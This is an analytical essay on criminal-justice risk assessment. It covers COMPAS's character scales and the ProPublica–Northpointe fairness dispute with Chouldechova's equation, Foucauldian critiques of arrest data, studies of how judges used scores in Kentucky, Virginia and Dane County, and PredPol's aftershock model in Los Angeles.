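Northpointe leaves the Criminal Personality scale out of both its recidivism scores. The guide puts it among the scales that "aim simply and accurately to describe the offender". Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) lists the scale's thirteen statements, which are meant to capture impulsiveness, lack of guilt, selfishness, dominance, risk-taking and a violent temper. People say how far they agree that others see them as "cold and unfeeling", that they can sweet-talk people, or that they feel bad about breaking a promise. None of the statements is about a crime. Deciles 1 to 5 mean a criminal personality is "unlikely", 6 and 7 "probable", and 8 to 10 "highly probable".

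These labels are ranks, though they sound like the results of a test for a condition. The lowest possible total for the thirteen statements is 13, which implies that each answer is worth one to five points. Someone who chose the middle answer every time would score 39. That score falls in the ninth decile of the combined norm group, so this person's criminal personality would be labelled "highly probable". About three in ten members of the norm group must get this label, however they answer. Because the group includes only people already under the control of the justice system, the scale cannot show whether their answers differ from those of people who have never been arrested.

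The Criminal Thinking scale works in the same way. It has ten statements, including "A hungry person has a right to steal", and someone who answered "not sure" to all of them would score in the top decile. Northpointe wants to detect excuses that make crime easier to commit, but people also gain points by agreeing that some offenders get into trouble because society gave them no education, jobs or future. The guide recommends that staff use a version of this idea, called strain theory, as one way to understand a case. A probation officer who explains a theft by blocked opportunities is interpreting the results, while a client who gives the same explanation scores higher for criminal thinking. This is a small example of power/knowledge, because the value of a statement depends on who makes it.

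The Family Criminality scale covers arrests of parents and siblings, parents' time in jail, and their drug or alcohol problems. Northpointe explains its relevance mostly by what children learn at home, though the guide adds that genes may transmit "criminality", an idea the eugenic criminologists shared. Ugwudike (2020), in *Digital prediction technologies in the justice system*, objects that predictors of this kind depend partly on whom the police choose to arrest. If the police arrest members of one racial group more readily than others, people in that group are more likely to have a relative with a record, whatever the relative did.

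### Diagnosis and types

Northpointe's guide tells staff to interpret the scores as a doctor interprets symptoms. A doctor reaches a diagnosis by asking about the illness, taking a medical history and running tests, and Northpointe wants staff to look for the causes of a person's offending in the same way. The guide describes the simplest reading of the chart as "Big bars, bad – little bars, good". More skilled staff use theories of crime to connect the high scores and work out the person's "pathway to crime". But staff cannot use a COMPAS chart to check whether poverty, bad company or temperament explains a particular theft, whereas a doctor can often order another test to find out whether a diagnosis is wrong.

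The guide's last chapter describes eight types of men and eight types of women. The software assigns people to the nearest type using their age and eleven need scales, including the three just described. One male type is "Socially Marginalized - Poor, Uneducated, Stressed (Habitual offenders)". These men are 37 on average and show little sign of a criminal personality. Northpointe suggests that they may steal or commit fraud to cope with poverty. The "Serious Versatile High Risk Individuals" have the most violent records and "a strong personal disposition to crime", and staff may want to test them for psychopathy.

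Another type covers men with decent jobs, stable homes and few previous arrests, whom the guide describes as perhaps "normal" people caught up in an unusual event. Their profile does not clearly explain why they offended. Northpointe advises staff to check the details of the offence and to remember that a small percentage of these men may be "faking good".

The types in the chapter resemble Ferrus's kinds of convict and the social types used in Illinois, but Northpointe is more careful. It found its types by searching for recurring patterns in the scores, and it leaves people who fall between two patterns untyped. It also says that nobody matches a type exactly, that staff should overrule the software when they disagree with it, and that the types are not a measure of risk. These cautions make the types less rigid, but staff are still meant to use them to identify what "kind" of client they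 have.

### Low risk, with a criminal personality

Northpointe separates description from prediction, so COMPAS can score a defendant high on criminal personality and still class them as low risk. *Evidence-Based Risk Assessment in a Mental Health Court* (Reich, Picard-Fritsche and colleagues, 2016) examined 242 assessments from courts in Brooklyn, the Bronx and Queens. These courts offer defendants with a serious mental illness supervised treatment in the community if they plead guilty. COMPAS classed 67 per cent of the participants as low risk for a new arrest, yet 55 per cent scored high on criminal personality and 54 per cent on criminal thinking. At least a fifth must therefore have been both low risk and high on criminal personality.

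Within two years, 42 per cent of the participants had a new arrest. The rate was about 30 per cent in the low-risk band and about 70 per cent in both the medium and high bands. Reich and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. Random scores would give 0.5. The general risk score reached 0.73, slightly better than in most of Northpointe's own studies.

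The scales based on questions about character predicted much less. Criminal personality had a correlation of 0.13 with a new arrest within two years, and it added nothing once the researchers accounted for the other scales. Criminal thinking had no significant relationship with new arrests. The researchers also built a simple score from age, the current charge, and past arrests for drugs, weapons and traffic offences. It reached an AUC of 0.79 without any interview. The comparison with COMPAS favours the simple score, because the researchers built it from facts that had already correlated with new arrests in this sample.

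Some of the statements may also pick up symptoms of illness. Restlessness, anger and acting without thinking are common in bipolar disorder, which was among the main diagnoses in these courts. Northpointe advises staff to be cautious when assessing people with chronic mental illness. The scale did somewhat better in a study of 6,485 California prisoners that the company reports in the guide. The rate of return to prison for breaking parole rules was 8 per cent higher with each step up the ten deciles, so it roughly doubled from the bottom decile to the top. The scale measures something, but these results are far too weak to justify calling it "criminal personality".

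The company, equivant, has since revised the tool as COMPAS-R. Its account of the revision, *Behind-the-Scenes*, explains that agencies had asked for a shorter assessment in which they could see how much each item counted. COMPAS-R has fewer items and an optional screen for trauma, and staff get the score by adding up points, as equivant's *Solutions* describes. This makes it more like Burgess's table and answers the complaint that the original formula was a trade secret. But equivant built the revision around the "Central 8", a standard list of risk factors in criminology that includes antisocial personality and antisocial attitudes, so the idea of a criminal character is still part of the theory behind the score.

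### Arrest as the thing predicted

Northpointe told agencies in 2012 that it had built the general recidivism scale to predict "any arrest (misdemeanor or felony)" within two years. The guide, published the same year, gives the scale's outcome as a new misdemeanour or felony "offense" within two years. The company used "arrest" and "offense" as if they meant the same thing.

An arrest is only a proxy for a crime. An arrest for driving with an expired licence counts as much as an arrest for robbery. The most serious problem arises when the police are more likely to arrest some offenders than others. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups commit an offence within two years, and that the police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in the first group and half in the second. The arrest rates will be 30 and 20 per cent. An accurate prediction of arrest will therefore make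 the first group look 50 per cent riskier than the second, and checking the scores against arrest records will not reveal the problem.

Much of the information behind the scores also comes from past arrests, so heavier policing can raise both a person's score and the chance that the prediction comes true. This effect may grow over time where the police use predictions to decide whom or where to watch. In two large Michigan studies, Northpointe's researchers partly avoided the problem by testing the scores against convictions, which require more proof than arrests. The scores predicted convictions about as well as they predicted arrests. But a conviction usually starts with an arrest, so counting convictions can exclude some mistaken arrests but does not reveal the offences that the police missed.

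### ProPublica's test and the company's reply

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a test of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where judges used the scores when setting bail. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Of those COMPAS had marked as likely to reoffend, 61 per cent were charged with a new crime in that time. Of those it had marked as likely to commit a violent crime, only 20 per cent were charged with one.

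The article opens with two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black woman of 18 with a few juvenile misdemeanours, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, and received a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white man of 41 who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools and received a risk score of 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for a large theft. Two cases cannot show how well a score works, however, and Borden's age and early arrests would have counted against her whatever her race.

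In its analysis of race, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) counts every score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, which combines Northpointe's medium and high bands.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended, by ProPublica's measure | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Scored 5 or more | 2,174 | 854 |
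| Of these, reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |
| Did not reoffend but scored 5 or more | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended but scored below 5 | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been marked as risky, while white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have been marked as safe. Northpointe's researchers, led by William Dieterich, replied the same year that the scores should be judged by how often people with a given score reoffend. Of the Black defendants who scored 5 or more, 63 per cent reoffended, compared with 59 per cent of the white defendants. A judge who saw such a score could therefore draw nearly the same conclusion for either group. The company argued that Black defendants were wrongly marked as risky more often because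 the two groups reoffended at different rates.

ProPublica also applied its two-year cut-off inconsistently, as the economist Matias Barenstein showed in 2019. It kept some people who reoffended after the cut-off but dropped comparable people who did not, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 per cent. Correcting the mistake lowers the share of warnings that came true but hardly changes the gap in wrongful warnings, because that gap concerns only people who did not reoffend.

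### Why both calculations can be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), using the base rate of reoffending, p, and three measures of a tool's performance. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, which was Northpointe's measure. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but are flagged anyway, which was ProPublica's main measure. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. One equation links all four:

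FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting people. For example, two groups of 1,000 could have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and a tool could have a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged, if 60% of flags are right | 500 | 300 |
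| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, six out of ten people the tool flags go on to reoffend, and it flags the same share of reoffenders. Yet a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group. That group has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people there, including more who do not reoffend. The group also has fewer people who do not reoffend, so a larger share of them are flagged.

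An agency could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17 per cent, but if 60 per cent of flags must still be correct, the tool can identify only about 26 per cent of the reoffenders in that group. Alternatively, the agency could let the share of correct flags differ between the two groups. Unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, no tool can give both groups the same false positive rate, share of correct flags and share of reoffenders identified.

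The equation explains most of the dispute over the table, but not all of ProPublica's findings. After accounting for age, sex, criminal history and later offending, Angwin and colleagues found that Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score for general reoffending. Other items in COMPAS, such as those on schooling and work, could explain some of this gap. The equation does not show whether it is fair to count those items against a defendant.

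### What both sides took for granted

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which errors mattered, but both counted a person as a reoffender if the county's records showed a new offence. The Foucauldian criticism starts from this shared definition. Ugwudike (2021), in *Data-Driven Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, draws on Foucault to describe such tools as "truth or knowledge producers", which create risk labels that determine how closely the state controls a person. On this reading, researchers who test fairness with arrest records cannot challenge the label, because they have already assumed that the records show who is a criminal.

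Ugwudike's 2020 article relies on the sociology of race, not on Foucault, but it supplies much of the detail. She uses "technocratic fairness" for the view that a tool is fair if it predicts equally well for different groups. She objects that the people who build the tools define both risk and fairness, while the people being scored have almost no say. She builds on the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin, who showed in *Constructing Recidivism Risk* (2017) how many choices developers make about data, predictors and the meaning of recidivism before a tool produces any score. Ben Green, in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020), adds that such tools can make an unjust system look more legitimate by presenting its decisions as objective.

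The criticism applies directly to Chouldechova's equation, which depends on the base rate. In Broward County the recorded reoffending rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. If unequal policing produced part of that gap, the rates used in the equation partly reflect how the police acted rather than how defendants behaved. None of the three fairness measures can separate the effects of policing from defendants' behaviour.

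Arrests can still be evidence of crime. The criticism makes sense only if there is a fact about who committed offences, whatever the police recorded, and Foucault himself treated crime as real. Researchers can study how well arrests track offending, and the answer varies with the crime. Victims of robbery or assault often report it, so the police rely less on patrols to find out about violence than about drug possession. For this reason, defenders of risk scores often prefer to test them against arrests for violent crimes.

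Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues checked this assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using police reports of violent crimes in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. They found racial differences in how often a reported offence led to an arrest, but the size and direction of the differences depended on the type of crime and its circumstances. Arrest rates also varied widely from place to place. Arrests for violent crime are therefore an imperfect measure of offending, but their errors do not all disadvantage Black suspects, contrary to a simple version of the criticism. Police reports leave out crimes that nobody reported.

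This reply defends the violence score better than the general one. In the mental health courts, 42 per cent of participants had a new arrest within two years, but only 6 per cent had one for a violent felony. Most of what the general score predicts is less serious, and the police have more discretion over many minor offences. The violence score has a better-founded target, but a rarer one, and in Broward County four out of five people flagged for violence had no new violent charge. Agencies that use COMPAS have to choose between an outcome that is easier to predict and one that better reflects serious harm.

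### Help and control

Northpointe's other defence is that the need scales exist to direct help. This is partly true. The company's 2009 guide recommends food stamps and budgeting advice for people who score high on financial problems, and help with moving for people in dangerous neighbourhoods. For high scores on criminal personality, it suggests training in avoiding impulsive decisions. A parole table of the 1930s contained no such recommendations. Northpointe also includes questions about things that can change, such as work and housing, and suggests reassessing people after eight to twelve months. This partly answers Laune's complaint that a score based on the past leaves no room for reform, although Northpointe concedes in its later manual that the risk scores mostly use information that cannot change.

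On the same pages, Northpointe also recommends control. It says a high score for criminal friends may justify restricting whom a person can see, and a high score for family criminality may mean limiting contact with relatives. For criminal thinking, it suggests a course to change how the person reasons, perhaps with close supervision. For very high scorers, it suggests a period in a "controlled setting" before other programmes begin. In one sample plan in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, the client is to keep a daily journal of thoughts and feelings and bring it to the next probation appointment. Another sample plan has a note that case plans "should include tangible sanctions should the person fail to comply".

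Foucault's account of discipline fits this mixture well, since observation and correction were meant to improve people as well as control them. A person who gets housing or drug treatment because of a COMPAS score may still be better off. The help comes with conditions, but that does not show that the conditions do more harm than good. To settle that, researchers would have to compare people who received such plans with similar people who did not. The validation studies only test whether the scores predict new arrests.

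Studies that compare scores with later arrests may also miss any harm that the scores cause. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, in *Making a Murderer*, describe how a prediction could help make itself come true. A high score might lead to a harsher sentence, which then makes later crime more likely, for example because the person loses a job. In such a study, this would count as a success for the tool. A high score could also lead to treatment that prevents a crime, which would make the prediction look wrong. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that research on fairness has paid too little attention to such effects.

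Their argument identifies a possible mechanism but does not show that COMPAS has triggered it. The validation studies also do not show that people who score high on criminal personality come to see themselves as criminals, which a full looping effect would require. Any effect on sentences depends on the judges. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, within limits.

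## What judges did with risk scores in Kentucky, Virginia and Wisconsin

When researchers measured how judges' decisions changed after they received risk scores or recommendations, the effects were mostly small or short-lived. Critics of risk assessment tools often assume that the score decides the case. Before these studies, Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis*, had argued that his COMPAS scores played too large a part in his sentence.

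### What the court allowed in State v. Loomis

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all its recidivism scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing this rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

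Loomis claimed that the use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret. He argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence, but the score described how groups of other people had behaved. He also objected that the tool took his sex into account.

Wisconsin's supreme court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. It found that Loomis could check the records and answers that went into the score, and that a judge who weighs a score alongside other facts still passes an individual sentence. The court accepted the use of sex because it makes predictions more accurate, since a tool that ignores sex tends to overestimate women's risk.

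The court also ruled that a judge may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that would support the sentence on their own. A judge may use the score to find low-risk people who could safely avoid prison, or to set the terms of probation. Any report that gives a judge COMPAS scores must warn that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that some studies suggest they overstate the risk that minority offenders pose. It must also say that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers had not designed it for sentencing.

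The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. A judge can comply with the Wisconsin ruling by stating other reasons for a sentence, even if the score influenced him, so written reasons alone cannot show how much scores affect sentencing.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

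In Kentucky, a court officer interviewed each person after arrest, scored their risk from 0 to 24, and phoned a judge within a day. The state's pretrial service had built the scale from Kentucky's own records, and most of the points were for criminal history, such as earlier failures to appear in court. The officer told the judge only whether the person was low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), and the judge set bail within minutes.

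In June 2011 a new Kentucky law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that 90 per cent of cases qualified for the recommendation, while judges had previously waived money bail in only 32 per cent. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14. Officials had calculated the points from measured outcomes, but the legislature decided which scores led to a recommendation of release. This is normation in Foucault's sense, although here the legislature was trying to get more people out of jail.

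Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar, studied more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the months after the law took effect, the share of defendants released without money bail rose by 13 percentage points, but by early 2016 more than half that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept (2020). The overall share of defendants who got out of jail before trial rose much less, presumably because many who no longer had to pay could have afforded to. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) put the rise among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants at 4 points, from 63 to 67 per cent. It would have been 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Missed court dates and new offences before trial also increased.

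The law introduced the recommendations and also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright tried to separate the effects of these two changes using about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. High-risk defendants received no recommendation, so any change in their treatment shows what would probably have happened to the others without one. Compared with them, low-risk and moderate-risk defendants became 15 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, from a starting rate of 31 per cent.

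A second test compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off score of 14. After the law, those just below it were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Some of this gap came from the word "moderate" and from differences in criminal record, which had already produced a gap of 6.1 percentage points before the law. Albright first estimated that the recommendation accounted for the remaining 7.6 percentage points, an increase of almost half over the 16 per cent rate for people with a score of 14. In a 2025 revision, Albright accounted for judges having used the risk level in only about 80 per cent of earlier cases, and lowered the estimated increase to between 30 and 40 per cent. The paper was still under revision for a journal in December 2025, according to Albright's CV.

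Most judges already knew the risk level, so they learned little new about the defendant from the recommendation. Albright thinks it gave them "reputational cover". If a released person commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature, while one who ignored it takes the blame alone. The bail figures are consistent with this explanation, but Albright did not observe the judges' motives.

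After accounting for risk scores, Albright found that the recommendation raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Overall, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If every judge had followed the recommendations, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher average risk scores.

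Most of the racial difference came from which judges followed the advice. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5 per cent of defendants were Black, and judges who saw few Black defendants changed their practice most. Once Albright accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the law, the unexplained racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Stevenson had also found no effect on racial disparities in release once she accounted for local trends. Across the state, Black defendants still gained less from the advice, but these results do not suggest that individual judges mainly used it to favour white defendants. The abstract of the 2025 revision does not mention race.

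Kentucky has also tried automatically releasing some people arrested for minor offences, without asking a judge. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, Albright (2025) found that this programme cut the hours they spent in detention by 43 per cent. Officials can therefore make a classification far more powerful by removing the judge's discretion.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies. The legislature wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, and people with low enough scores were recommended for an alternative to prison. According to The Washington Informer, defendants under 30 received 13 points for their age, while someone over 30 who had been to prison five times received only 9 for that record.

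Stevenson and Doleac, in the 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores influenced judges, lengthening sentences for people with higher scores and shortening them for people with lower scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over the years. The version published in 2024 similarly reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

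One reason is that the judges had aims besides preventing crime. They regularly gave young defendants more lenient sentences than the scores suggested. Youth raised a defendant's risk score because young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy because a young person seems less to blame. Foucault found the same tension in nineteenth-century courts and thought that questions of danger were displacing questions of guilt, but Virginia's judges still considered blame.

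The judges' discretion also had drawbacks. Arthur Dyevre and Ahmad Shahvaroughi, reviewing research on AI and judges in *Man and Machine* (2026), report that Virginia judges departed from the recommendations in favour of some groups, but gave Black defendants longer sentences than the scores alone would explain. In a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac, following the recommendations strictly led to less imprisonment and shorter sentences, with slightly more reoffending, which was roughly the trade-off the legislature had wanted.

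### The randomised trial in Dane County

The Kentucky and Virginia studies compare periods or groups that may have differed in other ways, but in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial. They tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool that more than 40 American counties use. The PSA adds up points for nine facts about a defendant, which its builders weighted using 750,000 records. It gives separate scores for the risk that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A separate set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation.

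In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the PSA. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job and family. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return.

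The trial ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in 1,891 cases the PSA made no significant difference to how often judges released people who went on to offend, or demanded cash from people who would not have offended. The result was the same for men and women and across racial groups.

Judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation about 70 per cent of the time. This does not by itself show deference, because judges often agreed with the PSA without seeing it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that where judges did not see the PSA, the judge and the PSA both favoured a signature bond in 54 per cent of cases, and both favoured cash in some others. In a further 21 per cent, the judge chose a signature bond where the PSA favoured cash. When the two disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was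 usually harsher than the judge's decision.

The trial covered one county and one tool, and a null result cannot rule out a small effect. The same judges handled cases with and without the PSA, so what they learned from the scored cases could have affected their decisions in the others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used simulations based on the Dane County data to show that a trial's design can change the effect it measures. The researchers have since run another randomised trial of the PSA in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from that trial to develop a method for evaluating and improving such scores.

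Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on decisions about bail and sentences. They cite an earlier review of 22 studies, which found small average reductions in imprisonment and reoffending but rated more than half of the studies as at serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. This is strong evidence that scores do not generally decide cases, although nearly all of it comes from the United States.

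### Whether an ignored score still has power

If judges often ignore scores, the tools have less power over defendants than critics claim. *Judging Risk* describes a case in which a federal judge found that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial service's recommendations for release as much as 66 per cent of the time. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, studied how judges use scores in pretrial hearings. According to a report on the research in techyes (2024), judges often deferred to the scores when they thought a charge reflected poverty or addiction, since a mistake would do little harm to their reputation. They were more sceptical in cases of rape or domestic violence, partly because they thought the tools underestimated the risk posed by defendants without a long record.

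A Foucauldian can answer that these studies miss part of how power works, because power also lies in who has to explain a decision. Kentucky's law began requiring judges to give a reason when they set money bail for a moderate-risk defendant, but not when they waived it. Wisconsin's court did almost the reverse by requiring judges to justify a sentence without relying on the score. In both states, officials set rules for what a judge may treat as a sufficient reason.

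Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that modern criminal law assumes people can understand rules, choose whether to obey them, and change what happens next. Courts therefore ask about the defendant's intentions and dislike convicting anyone on statistics alone. Geddes imagines a concert where 99 per cent of the audience got in without paying. If a court convicted someone on that figure, whether he had bought a ticket would make no difference. Similarly, a risk score makes a defendant's own reasons for staying out of trouble matter less than what he has in common with past reoffenders. Loomis raised much the same objection when he claimed a right to an individual sentence.

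Geddes does not call for a ban on the tools, and warns against nostalgia for the older idea of the self-determining individual, because that idea ignores the social causes of crime. The argument is strongest on what a score leaves out and weaker on what happens in court. Geddes assumes that people tend to defer to automated advice, but judges in Virginia continued to treat youth as a reason for leniency whatever the score. The concert example also concerns guilt, whereas bail and parole decisions have always involved guesses about the future.

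Albright's results support part of the Foucauldian answer. The recommendation changed bail decisions even though most judges already knew the risk level, so they were probably responding to who would get the blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found something similar in places with competitive elections for judges. Judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. A change in their confidence in the algorithm is unlikely to explain such a brief increase.

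These findings also challenge critics' view that a score is powerful because people take it for objective knowledge. In both studies, judges seem to have used the advice as protection, whether or not they believed it. And in Kentucky, the pressure was on judges to release people without the money bail they would otherwise have required.

Court records could provide a better test. If scores change what counts as a reason, judges who see them should explain their decisions differently even when they decide the same way. They might talk more about missed court dates, for example, and less about family or work. Researchers could compare the reasons judges gave in Dane County with and without the PSA, using readers who did not know which judges had seen it. If the reasons were the same, the Foucauldian reply would fail in that county. If the reasons changed but the decisions did not, the tool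 would have affected only how courts describe people.

Testing whether the duty to justify departures from a recommendation limits judges needs a separate experiment. A court could give all its judges the same scores and recommendations, but require a reason for departures in only half of the cases. If judges departed less often in that half, the duty to explain would be limiting them, and not just the score. The experiment would need to run for several years, because the effects in Kentucky and Virginia weakened over time.

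### Human predictions without a score

Judges predicted behaviour long before risk scores existed, and would still do so without them. Their predictions are hard to compare with a tool's because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, just as nobody could observe what prisoners refused parole in Illinois would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) partly overcame this problem in New York City, where chance determined which judge heard a case and some judges released far more people than others. The outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges helped them estimate how those jailed by stricter judges might have behaved if released.

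According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the results, judges released people with a 75 per cent predicted risk, mostly of missing court, at nearly the same rate as people with a 48 per cent risk. They paid too much attention to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and jail low-risk people accused of serious ones. In a simulation, a machine-learning model that the researchers built for the study, and that courts did not use, could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA on its own would have done worse than the judges, mainly by recommending cash bail for more people who did not need it.

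Judges also differ in how well they use their discretion. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining judges did better than the algorithm. They were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances, while the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict risk.

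Police officers in England and Wales have to predict which domestic abuse cases will lead to serious further harm, with little more than a questionnaire to guide them. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026), in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, adjusted for correct predictions that looked wrong because the police had then protected the victim. Even after this adjustment, the officers predicted poorly, and in some cases worse than chance. Using facts that were not in the questionnaire improved the predictions of more skilled officers but worsened those of less skilled officers.

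The researchers call the questionnaire "flawed", so the study does not show how officers would do with a better form or with none at all. But the officers were already dividing people into more and less dangerous, largely on their own judgement, and they would still have to do this if their forces withdrew the questionnaire.

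## Police records and predictions in Los Angeles

In the 2010s the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) used two programmes, PredPol to decide where officers should patrol and Operation LASER to decide whom they should watch. Both made predictions from police records, and officers who acted on the predictions created new records. Critics argue that such a programme can produce the facts that confirm its predictions. That would be a literal case of power/knowledge, because the records from each patrol would become evidence for the next.

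### Forecasting crime like aftershocks

PredPol grew out of research by the mathematician George Mohler, the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham and others, and a start-up company began selling it in 2012. An earthquake makes aftershocks more likely for a while, and criminologists had noticed that further burglaries often follow a first one at the same address or nearby. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided police districts into boxes 150 metres square and calculated an expected crime rate for each:

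λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λₙ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in box n at time t.
- μₙ is the background rate, which is high if the police recorded many crimes in the box over the past 365 days.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier recorded crime in the box, and the sum (Σ) covers all of them.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers.
- ω sets how quickly this extra risk fades.

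Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, about seven a year, and that θ and ω are both 0.1. A burglary immediately adds 0.01 to the daily rate, raising it by half. After a week the extra risk has halved, and in total each burglary accounts for 0.1 further burglaries. In this version a crime raises the rate only in its own box, while an earlier version also spread the risk to the surrounding area.

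The software estimated μ, θ and ω from the records. It started with guessed values, calculated how likely each past crime was to be an "aftershock" of an earlier one, used those probabilities to improve the values, and repeated this until they settled. Every morning at four it ranked the boxes, and the top twenty in each division went onto a printed map for each shift. Supervisors told officers to "get in the box" when they had time. The label "high risk" therefore applied to places, and each division always had twenty of them, however little crime it had.

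PredPol's formula does not include race, and the company told The Markup (2021) that this omission "eliminates the possibility" of certain civil rights violations. The formula also does not account for how the police learned of a crime, so it predicts where residents will report incidents or officers will discover them, which may differ from where most crime happens.

Benbouzid's *Who Benefits from the Crime?* describes how the software also monitored the police. It used GPS in patrol cars to show a box in red until a car visited, then in blue, then in green once the car had stayed long enough. Managers could see whether officers were doing their preventive work, much as the "intendants" in the parish schools Foucault describes watched the pupils who watched the class.

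Benbouzid also asked David Marsan, the French seismologist whose method had inspired PredPol, to try his algorithm on burglaries in Chicago. In Marsan's best model of the Chicago data, aftershocks accounted for only 1.7 per cent of events, and nearly all of the forecast came from the background rate. He doubted that the model could do better than an ordinary map of crime hotspots.

### Points for being stopped

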